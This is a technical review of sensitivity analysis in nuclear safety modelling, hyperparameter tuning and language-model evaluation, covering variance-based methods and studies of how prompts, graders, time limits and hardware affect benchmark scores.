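Nuclear engineers often have to make decisions about events they cannot test directly. They can study parts of a reactor accident in experimental facilities, but they cannot stage a severe accident at full scale, and a waste repository has to work for many thousands of years. Sensitivity analysis can identify which uncertain inputs matter most for the predicted outcome. Saltelli and colleagues cite Saltelli and Tarantola's 2002 paper on nuclear waste disposal for the distinction between factor prioritisation and factor fixing.

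Iooss and Lemaître list justifying a design's safety as one use of sensitivity analysis. Iooss works for EDF, the French electricity company. Their examples include Auder and colleagues' study of which inputs affect the flow of heat and coolant during a reactor accident, and other studies of how industrial facilities affect the environment.

The weld-inspection study by Iooss and Prieur used 500 runs of the real simulator. An evaluator of AI agents could plan a study of this size, but if each run took 17 hours, it would take almost a year on one machine.

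Safety arguments often depend on several connected simulators, such as one for an accident and another for the spread of released material. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* compares five approaches to judging whether to trust a simulator, including a NASA standard and a European regulation for driverless vehicles. Most rely on what developers report about their own models, with few ways to check it independently. They also assess one simulator at a time, but small errors in several acceptable simulators can add up to an unacceptable error in the combined result. An agent evaluation similarly combines a model, a scaffold, a simulated environment and a grader, so checking each one separately does not establish that the final score is right.

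### How often practice falls short

These case studies come from researchers who know the methods well, and ordinary practice is worse. For their 2019 review, Saltelli and colleagues found about 6,000 articles from 2012 to 2017 that mentioned sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty. They took the 20 most cited in each of 19 subject areas, reasoning that typical work in a field is probably no better than its most cited papers. They examined 324 articles and discarded 44 that contained no relevant analysis or varied only one factor.

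For each of the remaining 280 articles, they recorded whether the uncertainty and sensitivity analyses were each global or changed one factor at a time, whether it was mainly about a method or a model, and whether the model was linear.

| Feature | Share of the 280 articles |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis with global methods | 41% |
| Sensitivity analysis one factor at a time | 34% |
| Sensitivity analysis unclear or absent | 25% |
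| Model clearly nonlinear | 61% |
| Model clearly linear | 7% |
| Linearity unclear | 32% |

The review's headline failure rate of 42% is higher than the 34% in the table, presumably because it includes other kinds of failure. Either rate indicates a serious problem, because one-at-a-time analysis is adequate only for linear models, and few of the models were clearly linear.

The use of global methods varied widely between fields, from more than 70% of articles in immunology and microbiology to about half in engineering and about 10% in pharmacology and toxicology. Earth science and environmental science had fairly low rates even though both rely on large simulators. Of 35 articles about methods, 24 advocated global ones, but some of the others still recommended changing one factor at a time.

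UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), a popular summary from the Autonomous University of Barcelona, puts the failure rate much higher, at 96% of published sensitivity analyses. This figure probably comes from an earlier study that searched the text of articles for the names of global methods. Saltelli and colleagues call that approach rougher because it misses simple global methods and counts articles that use "sensitivity analysis" to mean something else. The 2019 figures are more reliable because people read the articles, though some of the readers had helped develop the methods they were recommending.

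Saltelli and colleagues attribute the use of poor methods partly to each discipline learning modelling separately. Researchers copy the methods of highly cited papers, so a poor method can become standard in a field. Many also lack the statistical training that global methods require. AI evaluators could easily repeat this pattern, since people who build new benchmarks often copy the test procedure of a popular older one.

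The review by Saltelli and colleagues also says that a global analysis usually uncovers errors in the model. Varying many inputs together runs a program under unfamiliar conditions. An evaluator who tries unusual combinations of prompt, scaffold and budget might discover that a grader rejects correct answers in an unexpected format. Fixing that error could be more useful than the sensitivity indices.

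### Sensitivity auditing

A technically correct analysis can still mislead if the analyst has chosen convenient ranges for the inputs. Saltelli and colleagues recommend sensitivity auditing for models that inform policy, especially when the developers know much more about a model than its users. An audit examines the whole process that produced the model, including its assumptions and the developers' interests. It also checks whether anyone has inflated or deflated the uncertainty to reach a preferred conclusion. The method has a seven-point checklist, which the European Commission recommends in its guidelines for assessing the impact of new policies.

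In disputes over regulation, companies facing new rules tend to exaggerate uncertainty to delay action, while regulators tend to understate it. An AI developer can have reasons to do either. If its model scores just above a danger threshold, the developer benefits from emphasising how uncertain the score is. When it advertises the same model's programming ability, it benefits from reporting one high score without a margin of error. An auditor could compare the two reports and ask why the developer treated uncertainty differently, or check whether the safety test used weaker scaffolds than the test behind the advertised result.

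Auditing relies on judgement and does not produce a number that anyone can check against an outcome. Auditors can also have interests of their own. But auditing addresses a problem that no sensitivity index can detect, because every index is calculated from the factors and ranges the analyst chose.

### What AI evaluators can take from this record

The strongest lesson for AI evaluators is about running time. The table shows how long the same numbers of runs would take on one machine if each run consisted of 100 ten-minute agent tasks.

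| Study | Uncertain inputs | Simulator runs | Equivalent time for an agent evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, aerosols, surrogates | 28 | 252 | 6 months |
| Iooss and Prieur, weld inspection, surrogate | 11 | 500 | 11 months |
| Herman and colleagues, river basin, Morris screening | 1,092 | 21,860 | 42 years |
| Sarrazin and colleagues, river basin, ranking by total-order index | 50 | 130,000 | 247 years |

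A large developer could finish the two surrogate studies in days by running tasks in parallel, and a small testing organisation could afford a reduced version. With eight factors, the aerosol design would need 48 runs to fit the surrogate and 24 to test it, or about 50 days on one machine. Noise in AI scores would require more runs, as would categorical factors such as scaffolds, which the aerosol study did not have.

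The record does not show that sensitivity analysis makes a score more valid. Lee and colleagues used their 84 extra runs to compare the surrogates with the simulator, so those runs did not test whether the simulator matched the atmosphere. Carslaw and colleagues likewise reported shares of variance for a model with 28 adjustable parameters, and later work found important parameters outside that set. An AI score that hardly changes with the prompt, scaffold, budget or grader could still be misleading if the test questions were in the model's training data.

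## Experiments on how machine-learning models are trained

Since 2014, machine-learning researchers have used sensitivity analysis to study hyperparameters such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters, and the batch size, the number of examples used in each step. The output is usually the trained model's accuracy or error on test data. Each run requires training a model, which can take hours, and the result varies with the random seed. These experiments are more like AI evaluations than the climate and river studies are, because their output is measured rather than predicted by a simulator.

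### Functional ANOVA

Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2014), in *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance*, brought variance-based analysis to hyperparameters under the name functional ANOVA. It uses the Hoeffding–Sobol' decomposition with a random forest as the surrogate:

1. Collect settings and results, often from runs that an automatic search has already made.
2. Fit a random forest, an average of many decision trees. Each tree divides the space of settings into boxes and predicts one value per box.
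3. For each value of a setting, average the tree's predictions over all the other settings.
4. Calculate each setting's first-order index from these averages, and the share due to each pair's interaction in the same way.

The averages in step 3 are exact for the fitted tree and take seconds to compute. The data are less dependable, because an automatic search concentrates on promising settings and may leave the forest with few runs elsewhere, even though the variance shares cover the whole space. The method is nonetheless probably the most widely used of its kind, according to *Finding One's Bearings in the Hyperparameter Landscape* (2024).

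Van Rijn and Hutter (2017), in *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets*, applied functional ANOVA, which divides the variance in performance among hyperparameters, to three types of classifier on 100 datasets. They then checked the rankings against actual tuning. They fixed one hyperparameter, tuned the rest by random search, and averaged the results over up to ten values of the fixed one, because in early trials fixing an important hyperparameter at a good default had made it look unimportant. Performance suffered most when they fixed the hyperparameters with the largest variance shares.

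They also point out that a hyperparameter can account for a large share of the variance on many datasets while the same value is best on all of them. Such a hyperparameter needs a good default but no tuning. *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis* (2025) objects that functional ANOVA does not show whether to raise or lower a setting. The variance shares don't show this, but the averages from step 3 do, at least for one setting at a time.

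### How a few bad runs change the ranking

In *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Klein and Hutter (2019) trained a small neural network almost a million times, covering all 62,208 combinations of nine settings four times on each of four datasets. They needed no surrogate because the grid was complete.

On the dataset that Klein and Hutter describe in most detail, the learning rate accounted for the largest share of the variance in error, but the shares of all individual settings and pairs of settings were very small. A few combinations of several settings produced errors far above the average, and these dominated the variance. When Klein and Hutter kept only the best 1% or 10% of configurations, other settings became important too. Near the best configuration, doubling the learning rate raised the error by only 0.7%, while changing the first layer's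 activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) raised it by 40%.

An evaluator who wants to know what causes disasters needs the full grid, while one looking for the upper limit of a model's ability needs the top of it. PED-ANOVA, a later method included in the tuning software Optuna, measures importance among good runs directly. It compares how often each value of a setting occurs in, say, the best 1% of runs and the best 10%, using the Pearson divergence:

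D = Σ (p/q − 1)² · q

Here q is a value's frequency in the larger group and p is its frequency in the smaller one. Suppose two optimizers are equally common in the best 10%. D is 0 if they are also equally common in the best 1%, and 1 if only one of them appears there.

In *Conditional PED-ANOVA*, Baba, Ozaki and Watanabe (2026) found that PED-ANOVA misleads when some settings exist only under others. Suppose only some scaffolds retry failed steps, and these scaffolds fill the top ranks. PED-ANOVA would then attribute the scaffold's effect to the number of retries, even if one retry worked as well as ten. Their version compares a setting's values only among runs in which the setting exists in the same form, so it attributes the effect of choosing a retrying scaffold to the scaffold.

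### HSIC and the best tenth of runs

Novello, Poëtte and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-Oriented Sensitivity Analysis of Hyperparameters in Deep Learning*, used HSIC to find which settings distinguish the best 10% of networks. They compared each setting's distribution among the best networks with its distribution among all of them, which let them use data from an ordinary random search. With 14 settings, the two-matrix design would require training 16 times as many networks for the same sample size.

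Researchers trained 1,000 networks on each of three problems, including MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). On MNIST, the activation function and the optimizer were among the most important settings, while the number of layers and their width mattered much less. A network with four layers reached 98.70% accuracy, compared with 98.82% for the best networks, which had ten layers. Users could therefore choose a smaller, faster network with little loss of accuracy.

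Novello and colleagues also analysed the worst 10% of runs. On CIFAR-10, the activation function mattered most in these runs. Most of the worst networks used the sigmoid function, and none of the best did. A safety evaluator could likewise analyse the most harmful results separately from the typical ones.

The study also ran into several difficulties that evaluators would face:

- In a curve-fitting problem with 10,000 trainings, layer width ranked 13th of 14 settings by itself but mattered in combination with batch size.
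- To put all settings on one scale, Novello and colleagues assigned each category an interval between 0 and 1. Their kernel then treats neighbouring categories as similar, so the result can depend on the order in which the analyst lists them.
- The CIFAR-10 sample did not cover the numbers of layers evenly. Novello and colleagues suspect that some networks ran out of memory or took too long to finish. They still conclude that the number of layers had little effect, but this can only apply to the networks that finished.

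### Morris and Sobol' methods on evolutionary algorithms

*Assessing Ranking and Effectiveness of Evolutionary Algorithm Hyperparameters* (Ojha, Timmis and Nicosia, 2022) compared sensitivity methods on the same four evolutionary algorithms, each with five to seven settings. Evolutionary algorithms search for good solutions by repeatedly altering a population of candidates and keeping the better ones. The sensitivity methods were Sobol' indices and two versions of Morris screening, one of which chose its configurations by Latin hypercube sampling.

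| Algorithms | Test problems | Configurations per Morris design | Configurations per Sobol' design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES and DE (one objective) | 33 | 300 and 400 | 700 and 900 |
| NSGA-III and MOEA/D (several objectives) | 10 | 140 and 160 | 240 and 270 |

The study used 10 to 30 runs of each configuration per problem, and 19 billion evaluations of the test functions in total. This was possible only because each evaluation is a short calculation.

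When one setting was dominant, all three methods ranked it first. This was the type of mutation for DE and population size for NSGA-III. Their rankings differed in other cases. For CMA-ES, the initial step size ranked third with ordinary Morris sampling and Sobol' indices, but last with Latin hypercube sampling. For MOEA/D, the most important setting also depended on which of three measures of solution quality was used.

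Ojha and colleagues attribute such differences to how each method samples the settings. But the two Morris versions estimate the same statistics, so they should largely agree with enough runs. A likely cause of the disagreement is that too few configurations were run. Sarrazin and colleagues needed 3,500 runs to rank the five parameters of a river model by total-order index, while the Sobol' design for CMA-ES had 700. Ojha and colleagues also used the signed mean μ, in which positive and negative effects cancel, and a product estimator for the Sobol' indices. The disagreement is therefore weak evidence against either method, though it shows the value of running two.

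### The multiverse of research choices

*Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022) used sensitivity analysis to test published claims. The idea of a multiverse came from psychology, where Steegen and colleagues had re-examined a study linking women's political preferences to their menstrual cycle and relationship status. Steegen's team listed the reasonable alternatives to each research decision and repeated the analysis for every combination. The result depended heavily on choices such as the definition of "single".

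Machine-learning experiments have too many combinations to run them all, so Bell and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to a sample. After a first batch spread evenly over the space, they chose each new run x to reduce the surrogate's total uncertainty as much as possible. The criterion is the change in predicted variance σ², summed over every point p in the space:

a(x) = ∫ [σ²(p, with x added) − σ²(p, without x)] dp

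The best next run is the x with the most negative a(x). Once the analyst fixes the kernel and noise level, σ² depends on where the runs are, not on their scores, so they can calculate a(x) before running x.

Ordinary tuning instead looks for the best combination of settings. Bell and colleagues compared the two strategies on a tumour-sample classifier that had two settings, giving each strategy 23 further runs. Tuning found what looked like a single good region. Exploration found about the same best accuracy but showed that the region was part of a long plateau, where one setting could take any value if the other was adjusted to match. A user who cares about a second goal, such as equal accuracy across social groups, can then choose among the points on the plateau.

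### The optimizer study

Their first case study concerned a 2017 claim by Wilson and colleagues that an older training rule, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, gives better results than the popular rule Adam. Later replications found that the advantage disappeared after tuning Adam's ε setting. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient (the slope of the error) plus ε, which prevents division by a number close to zero.

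Bell and colleagues trained an image classifier with each rule at 96 combinations of learning rate and ε, and measured the difference in test accuracy between the two rules.

| Setting | First-order index | Total-order index |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.990 ± 0.014 | 0.996 ± 0.014 |
| ε | −0.004 ± 0.0002 | 0.008 ± 0.031 |

SGD did better than Adam over a wide middle range of learning rates, and Adam did better at low ones. Adam also seemed to do better at the highest rates, where the surrogate's predictions were less certain. Whether SGD is better therefore depends on the choice of learning rate, which a reader might overlook. The negative index for ε is an estimation error, and the index's tiny margin must leave out part of that error.

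The design limits the result in two ways. First, each comparison used the same learning rate for both rules, although the best rate for one may not suit the other. An evaluator who gives two language models an identical prompt has the same problem, because the prompt may suit one model better. Second, the largest ε tested was 0.0001. When ε is much larger than the gradient, Adam's divisor is almost constant, so Adam behaves like SGD with momentum. The tested values may have been too small for this to happen, so the index does not show that ε never matters.

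### The batch-size study and its discarded runs

The second study examined reports that training with large batches produces models that do worse on new data. Bell and colleagues varied the learning rate and the batch size, which ranged from 16 to 8,192, using three network designs and three image datasets. Of the 224 trials, they discarded 9 that failed to converge and 115 that did not reach 99% accuracy on their training data, then analysed the remaining 100.

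On two of the datasets, test accuracy held up as long as the learning rate rose with the batch size. Bell and colleagues found no consistent evidence that large batches did harm once they accounted for the learning rate. The first-order indices were 0.03 for learning rate and 0.02 for batch size, and the total-order indices were 0.19 and 0.15, each with a margin of 0.11. The gap between the first-order and total-order indices suggests an interaction but does not establish one. In a separate test, the results were only 1.7 times as probable under a surrogate with the interaction as under one without it, or 2.9 times after removing the third dataset.

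Discarding the failed trials makes some sense for this question, because a model that has not learned its training data provides little evidence about how well learning carries over to new data. But the conclusion then applies only to training runs that succeeded. If large batches make success less likely, someone choosing a batch size needs to know that, and an analysis of only the successful runs cannot detect it.

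Discarding runs based on their results can also distort the sensitivity indices. In the worked example, an evaluator who dropped every configuration scoring below 57 would remove three of the eight.

| Factor | Average effect, all eight configurations | Average effect, five remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 4 | 0.3 |
| Scaffold | 12 | 9 |
| Budget | 6 | 14.7 |

The prompt's effect almost disappears, because one weak configuration stayed in the sample only thanks to the better prompt. The budget's effect becomes larger than the scaffold's, because the large budget now appears only with the good scaffold. Bell and colleagues selected runs by training accuracy rather than by the output itself, so the distortion could be smaller, but the surrogate still had to estimate the output in regions where runs had been removed.

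The filter also kept some useless models. All 22 models that passed the training threshold on the third dataset, Tiny ImageNet, had test accuracy of 1% or less. They made up more than a fifth of the remaining runs, and Bell and colleagues think they are probably why the choice of dataset had a first-order index of 0.83.

The 99% threshold is itself a research choice that a multiverse analysis should vary. A better analysis would report the chance of passing the threshold as a separate output and repeat the calculation with other thresholds.

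Bell and colleagues trained once per configuration and assumed that noise was the same for every configuration, but Klein and Hutter trained repeatedly and found that it differed between configurations. Bell and colleagues' experiments took a total of 1,138 hours on graphics processors and cost about $775.

### Explaining a single prediction

In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) applied Sobol' indices to the different question of which parts of an image led a trained network to its answer. They divided the image into an 11 × 11 grid and treated the brightness of each of the 121 squares as a factor. With N = 32, the two-matrix design took 32 × 123 = 3,936 runs of the network per image, or about six seconds.

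Fel and colleagues tested the rankings by greying out the highest-ranked pixels first and measuring how quickly the network's confidence fell. Their method did slightly better than RISE, the leading method that also needs only the network's outputs, and used half as many runs. On film reviews, however, deleting one word at a time did better than their method. Their masks had removed half the words on average, often including the ones that decided the answer. When they changed the input distribution so that the masks removed far fewer words, the two methods performed about equally well.

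Scholbeck and colleagues treat explaining a model's predictions as a separate branch of the field from explaining how training settings affect its performance. An evaluation score belongs with the second branch. Fel and colleagues measure a network's confidence on one image, whether or not its answer is correct, and the same masked image always gives the same confidence. An evaluation score averages graded answers over many items and varies randomly from run to run. At 17 hours per agent evaluation, 3,936 runs would also take more than seven years if done one after another.

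### Conditions that made the methods work

The training experiments had between two and about two dozen factors, all of which the researchers could set. Most were numerical, with ranges that a specialist could defend. The output was usually an accuracy or error that a program calculated from known answers, so grading added no uncertainty. Under these conditions, the methods identified the dominant factors reliably enough to guide tuning, and van Rijn and Hutter confirmed this with new runs. The results were less reliable for moderately important factors, categorical factors and samples with missing runs.

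Klein and Hutter also ranked all their configurations on each of the four datasets and found that the rankings were strongly correlated. The correlation was weaker among the best configurations. If scaffolds behave similarly, a scaffold that does badly on one benchmark will probably do badly on a related one, but the best scaffold may differ between the two.

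## Experiments that vary the setup of a language-model evaluation

Evaluators can run similar experiments on finished models by varying prompts, time limits and graders instead of learning rates. Teams that did so in 2025 and 2026 found that agents' scores vary widely between identical runs and that the effect of one factor often depends on another. The share of the variance they attributed to prompt wording ranges from about half to almost nothing, and much of this disagreement comes from how each team defined that share.

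### A complete grid of agent runs

In their coding-agent experiment, Wiedmann and colleagues tested all 432 configurations of five factors. They ran each configuration five times on each of four scientific tasks, for 8,640 runs.

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Information | None; the name of the relevant specialist model; also how to load and call it; also a full recipe for the task |
| Reasoning | None; written at each step and then discarded; written and kept |
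| Verification | No instruction; check the answer; also state the expected score and the evidence for it; also submit only if convinced |
| Time limit | 5, 10 or 20 minutes |
| Model | Qwen3.5 with 35, 122 or 397 billion parameters |

The agent does better on three of the tasks if it uses a specialist model. These tasks are estimating the redshifts of 20 galaxies, finding promoters (regions where a cell starts reading a gene) among 613 DNA sequences, and predicting how 300 RNA molecules fold. The fourth task is a set of 152 multiple-choice questions about astronomy, which the agent should answer itself because the specialist is weaker than the language model.

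For the first three tasks, the main score is the share of a gap that the agent closes:

G = (agent's score − language model's score alone) / (specialist's score − language model's score alone)

G is 0 if the agent does no better than the language model alone and 1 if it matches the specialist. This scale overstates how well the agents did on the redshift task. That task is scored by R², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for giving every galaxy the average redshift. The language model alone scored −2.70 and the specialist 0.75, so giving every galaxy the average would earn a G of 0.78. The agents' mean G was 0.75, although more than half of the completed runs had an R² no higher than 0.25, the cut-off for a genuine attempt.

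The grid was affordable, as the model calls would have cost about $2,000 at list prices. The runs would have taken about 32 days one after another. Each run was a single task averaging about five minutes, rather than a hundred ten-minute tasks.

### Noise and unfinished runs

Run-to-run noise accounted for an estimated 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts on the three tasks that reward the specialist. The share was 50% on the promoter task and about 65% on each of the other two. Selecting runs by their score can distort such estimates, so Wiedmann and colleagues also analysed all completed runs, for which the noise share was 61%. Moving the cut-off for a genuine attempt barely changed the result.

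Five runs are too few to measure one configuration well. The 95% margin of error for a configuration's mean was about 13% of the gap between a trivial score and the specialist's score on the promoter and RNA tasks, and 92% on the redshift task. But each level of the information factor covers 540 runs per task, so the average for a level is roughly ten times as precise. The grid is much better at ranking factors than at finding the best configuration.

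About 19% of the runs reached the time limit without an answer and received no score. The share of runs completed ranged from 62% on RNA folding to 95% on the astronomy questions and also differed between factor levels. The grid of scores is therefore unbalanced, which makes the factors partly dependent on one another.

Leaving out these runs also understates the importance of the time limit, because more time raised the completion rate but G measures only the quality of completed answers.

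### Task information ranked first

Wiedmann and colleagues ranked the factors by taking the difference between the highest and lowest mean G across each factor's levels and dividing it by the standard deviation between identical runs.

| Factor | Promoters | Redshifts | RNA folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 1.93 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| Model | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.25 |
| Reasoning | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
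| Time limit | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Verification | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

These values, which are not Sobol' indices, use only a factor's two extreme levels and average over all the other factors, so interactions can cancel out. Within this grid, information still ranked first in at least 99% of 1,000 bootstrap samples. In a linear model, it explained 26% to 41% of the variance left after accounting for the other factors, compared with 1% to 15% for the language model and about 1% or less for each of the rest.

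The result depends heavily on one level of information, the full recipe. On the redshift task, R² averaged about −0.5 at each of the three lower levels, but every completed run with the recipe matched the specialist's 0.75. Without the recipe, information would have had almost no average effect on this task. The model factor covered only three sizes from one family, and it could have ranked higher with a wider range of models.

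More information also hurt performance on the astronomy questions, where accuracy fell from 71% to 62% when agents received the recipe for using the weaker specialist. Almost all agents used the specialist even without being told about it, and they averaged 69% accuracy, compared with 97% for the language model alone.

Verification ranked last when it was tested only as a written instruction. In a further 4,800 runs, agents could use a tool that scored their current answer against the correct one. Mean G on the three specialist tasks rose from 0.82 to 0.92 for the middle-sized Qwen model and from 0.87 to 0.89 for Step-3.7-Flash, a model from another company. An ordinary evaluation cannot give agents such a tool, but the comparison shows that the verification factor can look negligible or important depending on which levels are tested.

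### Extra time helped only some agents

Raising the time limit from 5 to 20 minutes changed mean G by −0.07 for the small model, −0.03 for the medium one and +0.03 for the large one. These changes partly cancel, as positive and negative elementary effects do in Morris's μ, so the average across models understates how much the time limit affects individual models. Extra time also helped agents that knew how to load and call the specialist but had no recipe. Agents with less information gained little on average, and agents with the recipe did not need the extra time.

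The small model's score fell with longer time limits partly because weaker runs then had time to finish and enter the average. When Wiedmann and colleagues kept only configurations with at least three completed runs at every time limit, the score no longer fell.

They then ran the grid with Claude Sonnet 5, and the ranking changed. The time limit had the largest effect on all three specialist tasks, at 1.6 to 1.9, compared with 0.5 to 1.7 for information. For the large Qwen model, the time limit had effects of only 0.1 to 0.5. Sonnet 5 took fewer steps per minute than the large Qwen model and spent 73% of its time running code, compared with 55% for Qwen. It generated text slightly faster, so slow text generation does not explain why the time limit had a larger effect on it.

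Screening factors on a small open model before testing an expensive one can save money, but it can miss factors that matter for the expensive model. Screening on the Qwen models would have suggested holding the time limit constant, even though it was the most important factor for Sonnet 5.

### Four experiments on prompt wording

The largest prompt effects come from Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*. They altered questions from eight standard benchmarks in ways meant to preserve the right answer, such as adding typos, extra spaces or quotation marks, and tested six open-weight models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. With Y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, they split each model's variance into two parts:

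Var(Y) = variance between items of the average Y over prompts + average over items of the variance of Y between prompts

The first part measures how much items differ in difficulty. The second measures how often rewording the same item changes whether the answer is right. Romanou and colleagues ran each combination of item and prompt only once, so the second part also includes run-to-run noise, and they treat that part as an upper limit on the effect of the prompt.

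In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose, on a user's behalf, between $100 now and a larger sum later. They calculated the interest rate that best fit each model's choices, so the score measures patience rather than accuracy. For six models, they repeated the test with 36 prompts that differed only in the user's name.

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. Their 24 configurations combined paraphrases, numbers of worked examples, random characters and two temperatures (settings that control how randomly the model chooses words). In the fourth experiment, from *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and compared ways of grading the answers.

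| Experiment | Reported effect of the prompt |
|---|---|
| Romanou and colleagues | About half of the variance in answers for most open-weight models, and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones |
| Fish and colleagues | 0.31% of the variance in implied interest rates, compared with 97.9% for the choice of model |
| Ashury-Tahan and colleagues | At most about 0.5% of the variance in answers for any one factor |
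| Hua and colleagues | For one model on one benchmark, a standard deviation in accuracy of 28 percentage points with rigid scoring and 0.5 with a language model as judge |

### Different denominators

The first three results contradict each other less than they appear to. Suppose a model answers questions 1 to 60 of a 100-question test correctly with prompt A and questions 21 to 84 with prompt B. Switching from A to B raises its accuracy only from 60% to 64%, but changes whether 44 of its answers are correct. A weaker model scores 30% with prompt A and 34% with prompt B. The prompt's share of the variance depends on how it is calculated.

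| Calculation | Share due to the prompt |
|---|---|
| Changes within each question, divided by the variance of the first model's answers, as in Romanou and colleagues | 47% |
| The prompt's average effect, divided by the variance of both models' answers, as in Ashury-Tahan and colleagues | 0.2% |
| The prompt's average effect, divided by the variance of the four accuracy scores, as in Fish and colleagues | 1.7% |

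All three shares are correct. The first matters to someone who relies on individual answers, because it counts changes that cancel out in the average. Someone comparing average scores mainly needs to know that the prompt shifts accuracy by 4 points, which none of the three shares shows directly.

A factor that explains a tiny share of the variance can also shift average accuracy meaningfully, because single right-or-wrong answers vary so much that almost any average effect looks small in comparison. The largest share that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found, about 0.5% on the RewardBench dataset, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points in accuracy between prompt variants. They call such effects very small, but a difference of 3 points can decide a comparison between two models.

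Data from Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also show that individual answers change more than average scores do. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the model gpt-oss-20b was 94% accurate but gave the same answer in all 24 configurations for only 56% of the questions. A single different answer out of 24 makes a question count as inconsistent, and random sampling could cause some of the differences. They argue that consistency comes mainly from mastering a task, since accuracy explained 92% of the variation in consistency across models and datasets.

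In the experiment by Fish and colleagues, the prompt's share of the variance depends on which models they included, because the denominator includes the variance between models. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an implied interest rate of 11.3% in their main test, while the other five models ranged from 3.8% to 6.8%. Leaving out Gemini 3 Pro Preview would cut the variance between models in that test by more than 80%, so the prompt's share could rise even if the names had the same effect.

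The names may well have no effect. With 36 names, six models and the unexplained variance that Fish and colleagues observed, noise alone would give the names an average share of about 0.36%, slightly more than the 0.31% they found. The result supports ignoring names in this test, but it doesn't support ignoring prompt wording in general, because a user's name is a much milder change than a typo in the question.

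Differences between models explain some of the remaining disagreement, although neither a model's size nor its commercial status reliably predicts how sensitive it is. Romanou and colleagues measured the accuracy each model lost to the most damaging change in each of four categories. The average loss across categories was 2.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.1 for GPT-5, 3.6 for Qwen3 32B and 11.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and it might have lost less accuracy with more. A single change also altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

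Changes to the prompt can also interact. When Romanou and colleagues made two changes in sequence to prompts for Qwen3 8B, accuracy fell by up to about 45%, far more than with any single change, and the order of the changes affected the result.

### Changing the grader

Hua and colleagues argue that rigid grading creates much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts. For multiple-choice questions, they compared two grading methods. Log-likelihood scoring picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, without having it write an answer. Their alternative lets the model answer freely and uses another language model to judge whether the response matches the correct answer.

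On ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 prompts under log-likelihood scoring, but stayed close to 90% when the judge scored the answers. Switching to the judge also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open-weight models under different prompts from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA, a harder science test, the correlation rose from 0.15 to only 0.50, so the ranking still depended considerably on the prompt.

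The comparison changes both the grading method and whether the model writes an answer, so the mathematics results isolate the effect of the grader better. There, the rigid method extracted the final answer from the model's response and used algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions. Its ranking consistency and the judge's were both about 0.96. Careful rules can therefore work as well as a language model when answers have a precise form.

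Replacing the judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4o-mini changed most models' average accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 0.2 points or less. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash itself. When it judged its own answers, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across prompts, compared with 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

Hua and colleagues had people grade answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, with all 12 prompts. The human graders confirmed that the judge was usually right, but for 27% of the questions (48% on GPQA), at least one prompt changed whether the answer was correct. Rigid grading therefore explains many of the large swings in average accuracy, but better grading cannot remove the prompt's effect on individual answers.

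Grading might also explain part of the loss that Romanou and colleagues found. They asked for only the letter of the chosen option, so a right answer in another format could have counted as wrong. Regrading the same answers with a judge would show how often this happened.

Graders of computer programs can make similar mistakes. In *PerfArena*, Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026) ranked 13 models by the speed, memory use and energy use of their programs. They examined rejected programs and found 15 whose output differed from the reference only in formatting, letter case or line order. Their checks led to 21 fixes in how the system extracted programs and compared outputs.

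### Hardware and time limits

Rua and colleagues originally planned to use run times from LeetCode, a programming-exercise website that runs submitted programs on its own computers. They submitted each program five times. Among the 1,268 programs that the site accepted every time, the slowest run typically took 1.26 times as long as the fastest, and 8.5 times as long in the worst case. Memory readings varied much less, with the highest typically 1.05 times the lowest.

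That variation is large compared with the differences Rua and colleagues wanted to measure. On the LeetCode problems, the other models' programs took on average 1.1 to 1.6 times as long as those of GPT-6 Astra, the overall leader. Averaging over many programs would reduce the noise, but the noise in a single reading could easily reverse a comparison. They therefore measured all the programs on one dedicated computer. Results from another computer can be added to the same ranking only if it has the same hardware and operating system and its median results on a test program are within 5% of the first computer's.

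Hardware also affects evaluations that do not measure speed. In the experiment by Wiedmann and colleagues, running tools took 54% to 73% of a typical run's time, depending on the model. A faster processor would let an agent do more in ten minutes, so changing the hardware effectively changes the time limit. Wiedmann and colleagues limited time rather than steps because one step can be anything from reading a file to training a specialist model. Evaluators who set a time limit should also report the hardware.

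### Settings the evaluator cannot choose

Evaluators can adjust some factors for only some models. Rua and colleagues ran Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3-Flash at a temperature of zero and the other 11 models at their default temperatures. An evaluator must use the default if a provider's interface does not allow the temperature to be set. Temperature then varies together with the model, and the evaluator cannot tell which of them caused a difference in scores.

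Temperature may have little effect on accuracy when answers are short. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between temperatures of 0.2 and 0.6 on any of their six datasets. But they tested only open-weight models on classification questions, and the result may not hold for long programs.

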